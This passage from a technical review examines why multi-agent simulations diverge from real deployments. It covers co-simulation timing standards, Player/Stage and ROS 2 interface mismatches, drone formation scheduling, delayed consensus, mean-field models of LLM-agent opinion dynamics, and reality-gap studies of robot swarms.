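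Both arrangements comply with the standard. *FMI for Co-Simulation v1.0* explicitly leaves out the master algorithm. Version 3.0 added synchronised clocks for event-driven systems, but Hansen, Gomes and Kazemi (2023) point out that it still leaves tool makers to decide how to synchronise the models.

The High Level Architecture (HLA), whose current edition is IEEE 1516-2025, is stricter about order. In an HLA simulation, each message carries a time stamp, and a component must request permission before advancing its clock. If a message is due before the requested time, the component receives it and advances only to that moment. Components that use this service therefore process events in order of simulated time, even if the network delivers them late. But HLA does not restrict what the components represent, so two of them can exchange messages correctly and still model the weather differently.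 Many projects may also not benefit from HLA's time management, which *A Discussion of Time Management Concepts and Time Constraint Equations*, a paper in NASA's archive, describes as probably one of its least understood services.

Fixing the order of simulated events and the format of the data does not remove network delay. The delay only slows a pure simulation, but if the test includes real hardware, late data can spoil it. Pieper and Obermaisser describe, but do not test, a design that would measure the delays from time stamps, estimate missing inputs and stop the test if the delays grew too large.

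A newer standard, the Distributed Co-Simulation Protocol (DCP), covers real-time hardware. Segura, Calderón and colleagues (2023) explain how it times messages in *Testing the verification and validation capability of a DCP based interface*. Each component has a declared time resolution, and the master sets how many of these units pass between messages. With a resolution of 1 millisecond and a step of 5, a component sends its output every 5 milliseconds. For real-time runs, all the computers also need a common clock, which the surrounding system must provide.

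### What matching calls leave open

Two systems can accept the same calls and return the same types of data but still behave differently.

Timing is the most common difference between a simulated device and the real one, and some devices convey their data through timing. In *A Framework for Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing of an Integrated Architecture*, Schlager, Obermaisser and Elmenreich (2007) built an emulator of the ultrasonic sensor in a car's parking aid. The car's computer raises the voltage on one wire to send a pulse of sound, and the sensor raises the voltage on another wire when the echo returns. The time between the two signals gives the distance. An obstacle 1 metre away returns an echo after about 5.8 milliseconds, so an emulator that responds 1 millisecond late makes the obstacle appear 17 centimetres farther away. Schlager and colleagues therefore require a simulator's interface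 to match the real one in timing as well as function.

With Player, one call to Read() may not refresh every sensor, because a robot's devices send their data at different times. Owen notes that large items such as camera images may need several calls. A program can therefore combine a new sonar reading with an old image. Stage's devices also update at different times, but the interface does not make their delays match those of a particular robot.

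A simulator may also deliver every message within radio range, while a real radio drops some. Programs that share a message format can still differ in whether they resend lost messages. In ROS 2, reliable mode resends them and best-effort mode does not. If a subscriber requires reliable delivery and the publisher provides only best effort, ROS 2 does not connect them, even though their message types match. A test in which the simulator publishes in reliable mode would miss this fault if the real sensor's driver uses best effort.

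Programmers also have to know what a successful call means. The Player/Stage Manual explains that Player distinguishes between sensor data, requests and commands. When a program gives a speed command, the call can return without an error before the robot has moved, or even if it never does. Owen gives the example of robots that need a separate call to enable their motors, whereas the motors in Stage are always on. A program without this call will drive correctly in simulation and then stand still on such a robot. This is a false clearance, even though the code and the interface are the same in both tests.

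Sensor noise and the physical surroundings depend entirely on the model. In Stage, the calls that return a robot's position can give either its exact coordinates or an estimate based on its wheel rotations, which becomes less accurate as the robot drives. The description of the simulated world determines which one they return, so the control program looks the same in both cases. A program that navigates well with exact coordinates may get lost with the estimate.

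Testers can remove some of these differences by making the simulation more controlled, but this creates another problem. Schlager and colleagues give three conditions for a hardware-in-the-loop test to produce the same result each time:

- The simulator and the hardware share a clock, and the simulator has advance information about when the hardware will read a sensor or set an actuator.
- The values they exchange do not vary from run to run. An analogue signal can break this condition if the hardware reads it while it is changing.
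- Neither side has race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

Their car electronics meet the third condition because every action has a fixed place in a timetable. A group of independent drones has no such timetable, so two radio messages may arrive in either order. A simulation that fixes the order, as PX4's lockstep simulation does, makes runs repeatable but hides faults that occur only when the messages arrive in the other order.

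### From one thread to many machines

The order in which agents run matters most when they compete for something. Suppose two robots need the same charging dock, and each follows the rule "if the dock is free, reserve it and drive there". If a simulator runs the robots one after the other, robot A reserves the dock and robot B finds it taken. If they run at the same time, with the same code and interface, both can find the dock free before either reserves it, and both drive there.

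Oey, van Splunter and colleagues (2010), in *An Agent-Based Framework for Developing Distributed Applications*, propose moving agents through a series of environments with progressively less control over this order. The agents use one interface for messages, network settings and logs, whichever of four types of back end (the software that runs them) is behind it.

| Back end | How the agents run | Use | Limit |
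|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, one thread | One after another | Testing basic logic with repeatable runs | No two agents ever act at once |
| One machine, several threads | In parallel, or in rapid alternation | Finding faults that depend on concurrency | No real network |
| Several machines in lock-step | In parallel, but all wait for the slowest before the next step | Introducing a real network gradually | Nobody can fall behind by more than one step |
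| Several machines, asynchronous | Independently | Coming closest to deployment | Faults are hard to repeat, and developers rely mainly on logs |

The two robots would pass on the first back end and could collide on any of the others. Oey and colleagues warn that a system that relies on its agents running in a certain order works as expected only on the first back end, and that its developers have to change the algorithm before it can run on the rest.

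Their prototype included the second and fourth types and could also run the fourth in lock-step. Switching from one machine to many required changing one line of code. That covers only the work of starting the program in a new environment, not of making it behave correctly there.

They illustrate the difference with an auction system that traded several types of goods, each in its own auction. The original version was a single-threaded simulation on one machine that ran the bidding rounds of each auction in sequence. Developers then re-engineered it to run on several computers, with the auctions in parallel. To check the new version, they made all the computers finish each round before any started the next. This let them compare the two versions round by round, while the computers still worked in parallel within each round.

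Lock-step, in which the computers wait for one another, made the comparison possible by removing some of the differences between the two environments. These auctions were continuous double auctions, in which a sale normally takes place as soon as a buyer's bid meets a seller's price. If two buyers bid for the last item at almost the same moment, network delay can determine who gets it. Agreement in lock-step therefore shows that the developers rebuilt the auction correctly, but not that prices or buyers would be the same without lock-step. Oey and colleagues add that algorithms from the single-machine version may need to change to handle a large distributed system. They don't report figures for how closely the two versions agreed.

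### Seventeen drones under three schedules

Baiardi and colleagues tested the effect of the schedule by running the same agent program in a simulator under three schedules. Their agents follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program stores beliefs about its surroundings, goals to pursue and plans for reaching them. Each agent repeats three phases: sensing, deliberation (choosing a plan) and action.

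The three schedules differ only in how much of this loop the simulator runs as one uninterrupted event, although the finest schedule also makes it possible to model delays within the loop.

| Schedule | One event in the simulator | What cannot happen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group | Every agent completes one loop | Agents running at different rates |
| Whole loop | One agent completes one loop | One agent acting while another is still deliberating |
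| Single phase | One agent senses, deliberates or acts | An interruption in the middle of a phase |

The whole-group schedule resembles that of most agent simulators, which advance time in equal steps. The single-phase schedule is the most realistic for drones, because each drone has its own computer and doesn't wait for the others.

In the test scenario, one leader flew around a circle with a radius of 5 metres, taking ten minutes per lap. Sixteen followers had to surround the leader at a distance of 2.5 metres, equally spaced, and stay in formation as it moved. They started at random positions up to 10 metres from the centre and could fly at up to 1 metre per second. The leader repeatedly broadcast an invitation to drones within 5 metres. Each follower that received it calculated its place from the number of followers already in the formation and flew there.

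The team varied the loop rate and its drift for the whole-loop and single-phase schedules. The loop rate was 1 or 2 loops per second (Hz). Drift was the variation in that rate as a fraction of its average, so at a drift of 0 each agent kept a steady rhythm. The whole-group schedule always ran at 1 Hz without drift. Each experiment covered 1,500 simulated seconds, and the team repeated it 100 times with different random numbers. They measured error as the sum of the squared distances between each follower and its ideal position.

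Under the whole-group schedule, the error settled at a very low level once the leader had contacted the followers. Without drift, the whole-loop schedule gave the same result at both 1 and 2 Hz. Under the single-phase schedule, the most realistic of the three, the error was much larger at 1 Hz, and the drones kept their formation only at 2 Hz. A developer who had tested at 1 Hz with either of the coarser schedules would have approved a program that failed under the single-phase schedule.

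Drift revealed part of the problem even without the finest schedule. At a drift of 0.5, the formation worked reasonably well at 2 Hz but not at 1 Hz under both the whole-loop and single-phase schedules. At 0.7, the two schedules gave different results even at 2 Hz. Baiardi and colleagues found that the whole-loop schedule gave overly optimistic results mainly when the loop rate was slightly too low for the task, and that the two schedules' results converged at higher rates. A coarse schedule is thus least reliable near the minimum workable loop rate, which a developer needs to find, much as the Bordeaux simulation was least useful near the swarm's transition.

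The results don't show how much of the error came from the mixing of phases and how much from lateness, because the team also added random delays to deliberation and action under the single-phase schedule. These delays averaged one second each at 1 Hz and half a second each at 2 Hz. The coarser schedules can't include such delays, which is a good reason to use the finer one.

Lateness alone probably does not explain the whole error in the formation. The leader moved at only about 5 centimetres per second, so a follower that was three seconds late would be about 16 centimetres out of place. But a follower that acted on an old count of its neighbours could fly to the wrong side of the circle, so a small delay in one agent may have caused a much larger error in the formation.

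The program was also easy to break, because the team deliberately wrote simple agents that depended on close synchronisation. Their results show that a coarse schedule can hide a failure, but not how often it does so with programs designed to cope with delay.

### The "real" run had no drones

Baiardi and colleagues then ran the same agent program outside the simulator, in what they call a real-world deployment. All the agents ran as parallel threads on one desktop computer, and no drones flew. Separate software stored the agents' positions as coordinates, moved them towards their targets and delivered their messages. This was the second type of back end described by Oey and colleagues, with one machine and several threads.

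The error in this run neither settled nor fell towards zero, and Baiardi and colleagues conclude that it behaved as it did in the single-phase simulation. The run shows that the agent program works unchanged in both environments, and that the formation can fail when the operating system determines the order of events. It is weaker evidence that the single-phase schedule predicts the size or cause of the failure.

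The threads looped as fast as the computer allowed, which was probably much faster than 2 Hz. Faster loops made the formation more stable in the simulation, so a fast computer should have helped. Since the error persisted, something other than a slow loop may have caused it.

The software that moved the drones is one possible source of difference between the two environments. It updated their positions as often as it could and moved each drone by up to 1 metre per update. This matches the simulation's limit of 1 metre per second only at one update per second. With more frequent updates, the drones could fly faster than those in the simulation. The same movement calls would then have had different effects in the two environments.

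Baiardi and colleagues present the scenario as a demonstration of their method and acknowledge that they did not test it on real drones. A stronger test would run each agent on its own computer, at a measured loop rate and with real radio links, and compare the error with that of a simulation using the same rate and delays.

### The price of a shared interface

An interface that fits many devices has to leave out what only some of them can do. In Orocos's extracts from *Really Reusable Robot Code and the Player/Stage Project*, Player's developers describe this as the main drawback of such an interface. For example, if the standard interface for sensors that find markers in a room reports only each marker's direction and distance, a sensor that can also identify the markers has no way to report their identities. Developers can add an optional request to the interface or define a richer interface,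 but programs that depend on either will work with fewer devices.

Simulators limit the choice further. Player 2.1.0 had 38 kinds of connection for controlling devices, and Owen notes that many of them do not apply to Stage. A team that wants to test everything in simulation has a reason to avoid devices that use those connections, even if they would make the robot better. Stage's models are also deliberately simple. According to the Player Project's *The Stage Robot Simulator*, they should be "just realistic enough" for users to move control programs between simulated and real robots, while running fast enough to simulate large groups. The Player Project reports that many programs designed in Stage have worked on real robots, but it does not say how many failed.

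Realistic scheduling also takes more computing time, because the single-phase schedule has to process more events than the whole-group one. Baiardi and colleagues suggest fast, coarse simulations for early ideas and slower, finer ones later. This is sensible as long as nobody treats passing the early tests as evidence about timing.

Connecting real hardware can also take extra work even when the ports match. In an earlier project with a signal-processing board, Glinsky and Wainer's group had to rework some of their models because the manufacturer's software controlled communication with the board. They solved this by adding direct communication to their toolkit.

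When the simulator lacks something that the task requires, programmers may bypass the interface. Stage cannot simulate a robot pushing an object, so Owen's robot can't physically collect rubbish. Instead, when an object crosses a laser beam between the robot's teeth, the program gets the exact positions of the robot and all the objects from the simulator. It then moves the nearest object outside the map. These calls exist only in the simulator. On a real robot, the code for searching and avoiding obstacles could run unchanged, but the code for collecting rubbish would have to be replaced with code that the simulation had not tested.

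Owen recommends keeping all calls to Player in one file, so that programmers can find them easily when the software or the robot changes. If they also keep the simulator-only calls in a separate file, they can see which parts of the robot's behaviour still need testing on real hardware.

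## Why can accurate models of each agent give a wrong prediction for the group?

Engineers can validate a model of one drone, run the same code in simulation and in flight, and still predict the wrong behaviour for thirty drones. Interaction between agents can turn a small error in each agent's model into a large error for the group, and it can also produce emergent behaviour.

### Patterns that only a simulation can reveal

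In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a group pattern weakly emergent if the rules for the parts and the external conditions fully determine it, but only a simulation can derive it, because no formula gives the answer sooner than running the rules step by step. External conditions include the starting state, chance events and anything that enters from outside.

Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive. The table shows what happens to a single row of live cells on an otherwise empty grid.

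| Live cells in the row | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | A row of three that flips between horizontal and vertical for ever |
| 4 | A ring of six cells that never changes, after 2 steps |
| 5 | Four separate flipping rows of three, after 6 steps |
| 6 | Nothing; the last cells die at step 12 |

One extra cell changes the outcome, though every cell follows the same rule. Bedau also describes a five-cell shape, the R pentomino, which grows irregularly and throws off debris. The only known way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

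If a failure is weakly emergent, it can only be found by running the group, so even flawless tests of single agents will miss it. Looking twice as far ahead also takes about twice the computing effort. Bedau adds that a general claim, such as "this flock never splits", requires simulations from many starting conditions, because one successful run covers only one case. Any error in the modelled rule also carries over into the simulation.

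A slight error in the rule used to model each agent can cause a large error in the prediction for the group. Feedback between agents can amplify the error, it can push the group across a threshold, or a large group can give it more chances to affect the outcome.

### Feedback on late information

Late information can turn a correction into an oscillation. Olfati-Saber and Murray analysed this in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), using agents that have to agree on a number such as a common altitude. Each agent moves towards its neighbours' values, but its information is τ seconds old:

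dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij [x_j(t − τ) − x_i(t − τ)]

Here x_i is agent i's value and a_ij is the weight it gives to neighbour j. At a weight of 1 per second, an agent whose only neighbour is 2 metres higher climbs at 2 metres per second.

Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, state the condition for agreement using the Laplacian, a matrix that records the links. With unit weights, its diagonal holds each agent's number of neighbours, and an entry of −1 marks each link. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement would fade without delay. If the links work both ways and connect the whole group, the agents agree on the average of their starting values if and only if

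τ < π/(2λ_n)

where λ_n is the largest eigenvalue. The derivation is short when all n agents link to one another at unit weight:

1. An agent's gaps to all the others add up to n times its distance from the group average.
2. The average stays fixed, because the agents in each pair pull on each other equally. Each agent's distance e from the average therefore follows de/dt = −n × e(t − τ), so the largest eigenvalue is n.
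3. On the border between fading and growing, e swings steadily as sin(ωt). Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt), while the rule gives −n sin(ωt − ωτ).
4. As the delay increases from zero, these two first match when ω = n and ωτ = π/2, which gives nτ = π/2. Disagreement fades at shorter delays and grows at longer ones.

At the limit of stability, each correction arrives a quarter of a swing late. An agent crossing the average is still acting on the reading taken when it was farthest from the average, so it overshoots by as much as it did on the previous swing. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, the limit is π/(2 × 0.05) = 31.4 agents.

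| Agents | n × τ (limit 1.571) | Size of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | More than halves every 0.05 seconds |
| 31 | 1.55 | Shrinks by about 17% a second |
| 32 | 1.6 | Grows by about 30% a second |
| 100 | 5 | More than doubles every 0.05 seconds |

In a test, ten agents would quickly agree, but a hundred exact copies of them would oscillate ever more widely until their motors reached their limits. The size of the group also determines how much a measurement error matters. If the true delay is 0.055 seconds, the largest group that can reach agreement falls from 31 agents to 28. Ten agents would still agree, but a group of 30 would pass in simulation and fail in reality.

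This dependence on size comes from the choice of weights. If each agent divides its weights by n, the largest eigenvalue is 1, and a group of any size tolerates delays of up to 1.57 seconds. However, the agents then take longer to agree. Without delay, ten agents with unit weights cut their disagreement by 63 per cent in a tenth of a second, but with the divided weights they need one second.

Limiting the number of neighbours also helps a group tolerate delay. On a ring where each agent links to its four nearest neighbours, the largest eigenvalue never exceeds 6.25, so a ring of any size tolerates a delay of about 0.25 seconds. A hub reduces the tolerance. If 99 agents link only to one central agent, the largest eigenvalue is 100, the same as if all hundred linked to one another. Olfati-Saber and colleagues warn that networks with hubs are fragile to delay.

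Whether the agents reach agreement depends on the source of the delay as well as its length. In the rule above, an agent uses an old reading of its own value as well as its neighbours'. If only the neighbours' values arrive late, the agents still reach agreement under any fixed delay, as *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms* shows, though they may no longer settle on the average. *New Results on Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms* (2020) describes this situation as inevitable in networks spread over large distances, such as agents that communicate over the internet. A slow motor delays an agent's whole response, which has the same effect as the delay in the rule above. Two simulations of a hundred agents could therefore give opposite predictions if both include a delay of 0.05 seconds but one places it in the radio and the other in the motors.

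More information can also make a group less stable. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a vehicle controller that has a comfortable safety margin when they analyse one vehicle alone, but a smaller margin in formation. The formation becomes unstable when vehicle 1 also uses its position relative to vehicle 6. This happens even though each vehicle averages over its neighbours, so dividing the weights does not make every design safe.

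These failures are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because engineers can predict them mathematically without running a simulation. Fax and Murray proved in 2004 that engineers can check a formation of identical vehicles with linear dynamics by analysing a single vehicle once for each eigenvalue of the network. This analysis has to include the network, which a test of one isolated vehicle leaves out.

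### Near a threshold

Close to a threshold, nearly identical agents can produce opposite groups. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of language-model agents that each supported one of two opinions. At every step, one agent saw what all the others currently supported and chose again, with no memory of earlier steps. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For almost all the models and opinions, an agent's probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

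P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and h is its own leaning. A large group settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Suppose β is 2 and 95 per cent of a large group starts with the second opinion, although every agent leans towards the first. If h is 0.25, about 90 per cent of the group still holds the second opinion once it settles, but if h is 0.28, about 99 per cent end up holding the first. The majority switches when h exceeds about 0.266. Raising h from 0.25 to 0.28 changes a single agent's probability of choosing the first opinion by at most 3 percentage points. To detect such a difference 80 per cent of the time, testers could need more than 4,000 trials of each kind of agent. A model of the agent could therefore pass ordinary validation and still predict the wrong majority opinion.

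Two groups of identical agents can also behave differently because of something that happened before the test began. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents and temporarily added 35 that never changed their opinion. For one pair of opinions, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the team removed the extra agents. For another pair, the group returned to its original opinion even when the team had temporarily added 225 such agents.

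### More agents and more steps

A general bound shows how errors can add up. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose the modelled distribution of each agent's next state is always within ε of the true one, whatever state the group is in. Suppose also that the agents' transitions are independent once the joint state is known. For n agents over T steps, the model's error in the probability of any group event is then at most

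n × T × ε

Suppose the real and modelled groups run side by side from the same start, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. Until a move differs, both groups are in the same state, so the next pair of corresponding moves differs with a probability of at most ε. The probability that at least one of the n × T moves differs can't exceed the sum of these limits, which is n × T × ε.

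With an ε of 0.001, the bound soon stops being useful:

| Agents | Steps | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bounds in the last two rows rule nothing out. Ten drones that each make ten decisions a second for five minutes make 30,000 moves. To keep the bound at 5 per cent, the model of each drone would need an ε below about 0.0000017. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) derives a related bound for agents that learn from simulated experience. This bound limits the gap between an agent's predicted and real rewards in terms of the errors in its models of the environment and of the other agents.

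The actual error can be much smaller than the upper bound. Suppose a hundred agents each toss a coin a thousand times, and the coins land heads with a probability of 0.501 instead of the modelled 0.5. The bound is 100, but the total variation distance between the modelled and true distributions of histories is about 0.25. The model also predicts an average of 50 heads per round when the true average is 50.1, a difference that would rarely matter. The error isn't amplified here because the coins don't influence one another, whereas the interaction in the delayed-agreement example did amplify it.

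The bound also depends on independence, and a model can describe every agent perfectly and still get this wrong. Suppose each of ten drones loses its radio link 10 per cent of the time. If the losses are independent, all ten lose contact together one ten-billionth of the time. If the drones share a channel that fails for everyone, they all lose contact 10 per cent of the time. Tests of single drones would give the same result in both cases.

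Agents built on similar language models can share weaknesses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse". If one agent misreads an instruction, the agents meant to check its work may misread it too.

### When the group is easier to predict than its members

Groups can still be predictable despite these problems. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule beyond a few collisions, but a thermometer and a pressure gauge give steady readings, so anyone who needs only the temperature can ignore the paths.

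The same can hold for systems that seem to require a full simulation. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that describes how the blocks change. They found such rules for examples from every class of these systems, including some with no known way to predict their exact behaviour without simulating each step. Whether a behaviour is weakly emergent therefore depends on what is being predicted. It may be possible to predict the average spacing of a group of drones an hour from now without a simulation, even if predicting each drone's exact position requires one.

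Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* argues that a pattern is weakly emergent only if it both requires a simulation and is compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of details can capture it. A flock would qualify, because its heading and spacing describe most of what it does. Compressibility also makes a group pattern practical to predict, since a tester can check two numbers more easily than a thousand positions.

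Mean-field models, a common way to predict averages, replace the many individual influences on an agent with the average state of the group, as in the equation m = tanh[β(m + h)]. De Marzo and colleagues measured how agents responded to majorities of different sizes, estimated β and h, and calculated which groups would stay stuck on the opinion their members leaned against. They tested these predictions on 20 pairs of opinions for each of nine language models, with ten runs per pair, starting with 95 per cent of the agents holding that opinion. The calculated boundary correctly separated the groups that kept it from those that returned to the opinion they leaned towards. The theory also closely matched the number of stubborn agents needed to change a group's opinion.

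This is good evidence that accurate models of agents can predict a group's behaviour, even its thresholds. However, the measurements included each agent's response to the others, which testing an agent alone would have missed. Every agent also saw the whole group, so the group average influenced each one. A drone that receives signals only from its nearest neighbours may respond to a local cluster that differs from the average.

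### When mean-field predictions fail

Mean-field models suit large groups, and their error over a fixed period usually shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of agents N grows. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) proves this for groups whose members differ. The result concerns probabilities, which the paper checks by averaging 1,000 simulated runs. A single run may look quite different from the average.

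Suppose β is 2 and the group has no leaning (h is 0). If the group starts evenly split, the mean-field equation predicts that it will stay evenly split forever. In any actual run, a chance imbalance grows until about 98 per cent of the agents agree. Half the runs end on each side, so the prediction matches the average of many runs but is wrong for nearly every individual run.

Long-run predictions need an extra condition. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) points out that accuracy over a limited time does not imply accuracy in the long run. *Bias and Refinement of Multiscale Mean Field Models* (2022) extends its 1/N result to the long run only by assuming that the system has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from every starting state. According to *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (2018), the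 accuracy holds equally well at all times if the system also returns to that equilibrium exponentially fast, but not if it returns more slowly.

When there are two equilibria, a finite group can cross from one to the other by chance. In the example where h was 0.25, the large group stayed on the opinion its members leaned against. A group of 50 would pass the tipping point if about six agents changed their minds, which would probably happen before long. A group of 5,000 would need a net change of about 545 agents, so it could stay stuck for a very long time. A test with 50 agents could therefore suggest that the group corrects itself, even though a larger deployment would not.

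Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence on size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Their agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words, scoring points if the choices matched. To simulate large groups with less computation, the team recorded how likely a language model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories of its last five meetings.

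In small groups, early luck often decided which word everyone adopted. The larger the group, the more often the same word won. With GPT-4o and one word pair, it won 63, 72, 98 and then 100 per cent of runs as the group grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. In one case, agents that individually preferred one word converged on the other, but only in groups of six or more.

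Beyond those sizes, the mean-field model predicted the outcome. It also accounted for the exceptions, such as large groups of Llama agents that never settled on either of two words because neither consensus was stable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, similarly found that the size of the minority needed to overturn an established convention varied with group size before levelling off at a value that a mean-field model reproduced. A large group can therefore be easier to predict than a small one, but a small test group may be a poor guide to how a large group will behave.

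### Looking for fragile predictions

Engineers can use sensitivity analysis to check whether a prediction depends on small errors. They vary each uncertain input within its measurement error, rerun the group simulation from many starting states and see whether the outcome changes.

Modellers also need to vary inputs together. In the delayed-agreement example, 28 fully linked agents with a delay of 0.05 seconds have an nτ of 1.4, below the limit of 1.571. Increasing the delay by 10 per cent raises this to 1.54, and increasing the weights by 5 per cent instead raises it to 1.47, so the group remains stable in either case. With both errors at once, the value is 1.62 and the group's oscillations grow.

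Varying the starting state at random can miss rare failures. If one starting state in a hundred leads to a failure, 100 random runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. An automated search instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones.

Kidney and Denzinger, in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, used such a search on a student team's software for a simulated earthquake rescue. Two student agents dug for survivors alongside two tester agents. Some survivors lay under rubble that only several agents digging together could remove. The search worked as follows:

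1. The program created seven random plans, each listing every action of both testers over 50 rounds.
2. It ran each plan and scored it by how many survivors the student team rescued.
3. It combined and altered the better plans, often changing the actions just before the student team scored a point.
4. The new plans replaced the worst ones, and the process continued for ten generations.

One series of searches was for testers that helped the student team, and another was for testers that hindered it. The table shows the student team's points in each of six simulated worlds.

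| World | Alone | With a second copy of itself (better score) | With evolved helpers | With evolved opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Designed 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Designed 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

Lower scores are to be expected against opponents, but Kidney and Denzinger also found unexpected behaviour in the runs in the first and third designed worlds. When a tester came near, the student agents sometimes ignored survivors they could have dug out alone. After a while they stopped acting altogether, although they had enough energy and time to continue. Testing the team alone or with a second copy had not revealed this, and the testers that provoked it were much simpler than the agents under test.

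Each search took about five hours, even with so few plans and agents. A search also shows only that a failure is possible in the simulator, not how often it would occur with ordinary teammates. The program found the frozen agents because they rescued fewer survivors, but it could miss strange behaviour that didn't lower the team's score, because the scoring rule didn't favour plans that provoked it.

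## What happened when simulated group behaviour was compared with the field?

Few research teams have simulated a group of interacting agents and then measured a real group doing the same thing. The main cases come from robot swarms, motorway traffic, computer networks, petrol prices and a retailer's supply chain. Some comparisons are much closer than others. Swarm researchers ran identical programs in simulation and on robots, but economists studying petrol prices could only look for a pattern resembling the simulated one.

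### Robot swarms designed in simulation

The designer of a robot swarm has to write rules for individual robots that make the whole group do something useful. It is hard to predict how a rule will affect the group, so some researchers use a search program that tries thousands of candidate rules in simulation and keeps those with the best group score.

*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012; full version 2014) compared two design methods on two missions, gathering in one place and foraging. EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds. Vanilla, the team's own method, can only combine ready-made behaviours, such as stopping or wandering at random, with rules for switching between them. The team gave each method a limit of 10,000, 50,000 or 200,000 simulated runs. For each limit, they produced 20 designs and ran each one once on real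 robots.

EvoStick outperformed Vanilla in simulation but did worse on the robots. To test whether Vanilla's search algorithm explained the reversal, Francesca and colleagues built a third method that combined EvoStick's neural network with Vanilla's search algorithm. It never outperformed EvoStick, either in simulation or in a smaller set of robot tests, so Vanilla's advantage on the robots must have come from its restricted set of behaviours.

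More advanced ways of evolving neural networks did not solve the problem. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested nine neural-network methods on five missions, with 20 small wheeled robots in a walled arena of 4.91 square metres. In the foraging mission, for example, the score was the number of round trips the robots made between food and nest in three minutes. Each method produced ten designs per mission and was allowed 200,000 simulated runs for each design. For comparison, the team also tested a random walk with no optimisation and Chocolate, a later method from the same family as Vanilla.

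| Method | In simulation | On the real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | About as good as Chocolate, sometimes better | Only marginally better than the random walk |
| Chocolate | Good | Somewhat worse than in simulation, but significantly better than the neural networks |
| Random walk | Worst | Almost unchanged |

The few differences between the neural-network methods in simulation disappeared on the robots. All the methods had used the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulated sensors and motors and varying the starting positions.

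The random walk scored about the same in simulation and on real robots, which suggests that the simulator reproduced the robots' basic movement reasonably well. Hasselmann and colleagues found two main differences in how the other swarms moved. Real robots got stuck against walls and one another, while simulated ones slipped past, probably because the simulator underestimated friction. Some real robots also followed irregular paths where the simulated ones moved in neat circles, probably because real robots differ slightly in their sensors and motors. Both differences grew as the robots crowded together, so the error lay partly in how the simulator modelled individual robots and partly in how it modelled their physical interaction.

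Chocolate's robots had the same friction and small differences but coped much better, so the size of the reality gap depended on the program as well as the simulator. A neural network can represent almost any reaction to its sensors, so a long search can overfit, finding reactions that work only because of some quirk of the simulator. The navigation programs tested by Kadian and colleagues learned to slide along walls in much the same way. Chocolate has fewer possible behaviours to choose from, so it has fewer ways to exploit such quirks.

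### Testing in a deliberately altered simulator

If overfitting is the cause, a swarm program should also do worse in any simulator that differs from the one it was designed in. Ligot and Birattari (2020), in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, tested this without robots. They designed programs in one simulator and ran them in an altered one, which they call a pseudo-reality. They chose the alterations by hand in one experiment and drew them at random from a range in another. Both reproduced the pattern seen on real robots, including reversals in which the better program in the first simulator was the worse one in the second. *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) calls such a reversal a rank inversion.

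These experiments show that programs can fail in a second environment that is different from the first but no more complicated. The reality gap therefore does not require reality to be more complicated than the simulator, although people often explain it that way.

The technique gives testers an inexpensive check on a design:

1. Design the program in the original simulator and record its score.
2. Run the same program, unchanged, in the altered simulator.
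3. If the score falls sharply, treat the program as fragile and don't rely on its original score.

The alterations can be simple. For example, *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* changes the noise in the robots' distance, light and floor sensors, the randomness in their wheel movements and the share of messages they lose.

Ligot and Birattari (2022) checked how well altered simulators predict results on real robots in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*. They collected 1,021 control programs from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions, with real-robot scores for every program. They measured error as ((predicted score − real score)/real score)². For example, if the simulator predicted 20 collected items and the real robots collected 10, the error would be 1.

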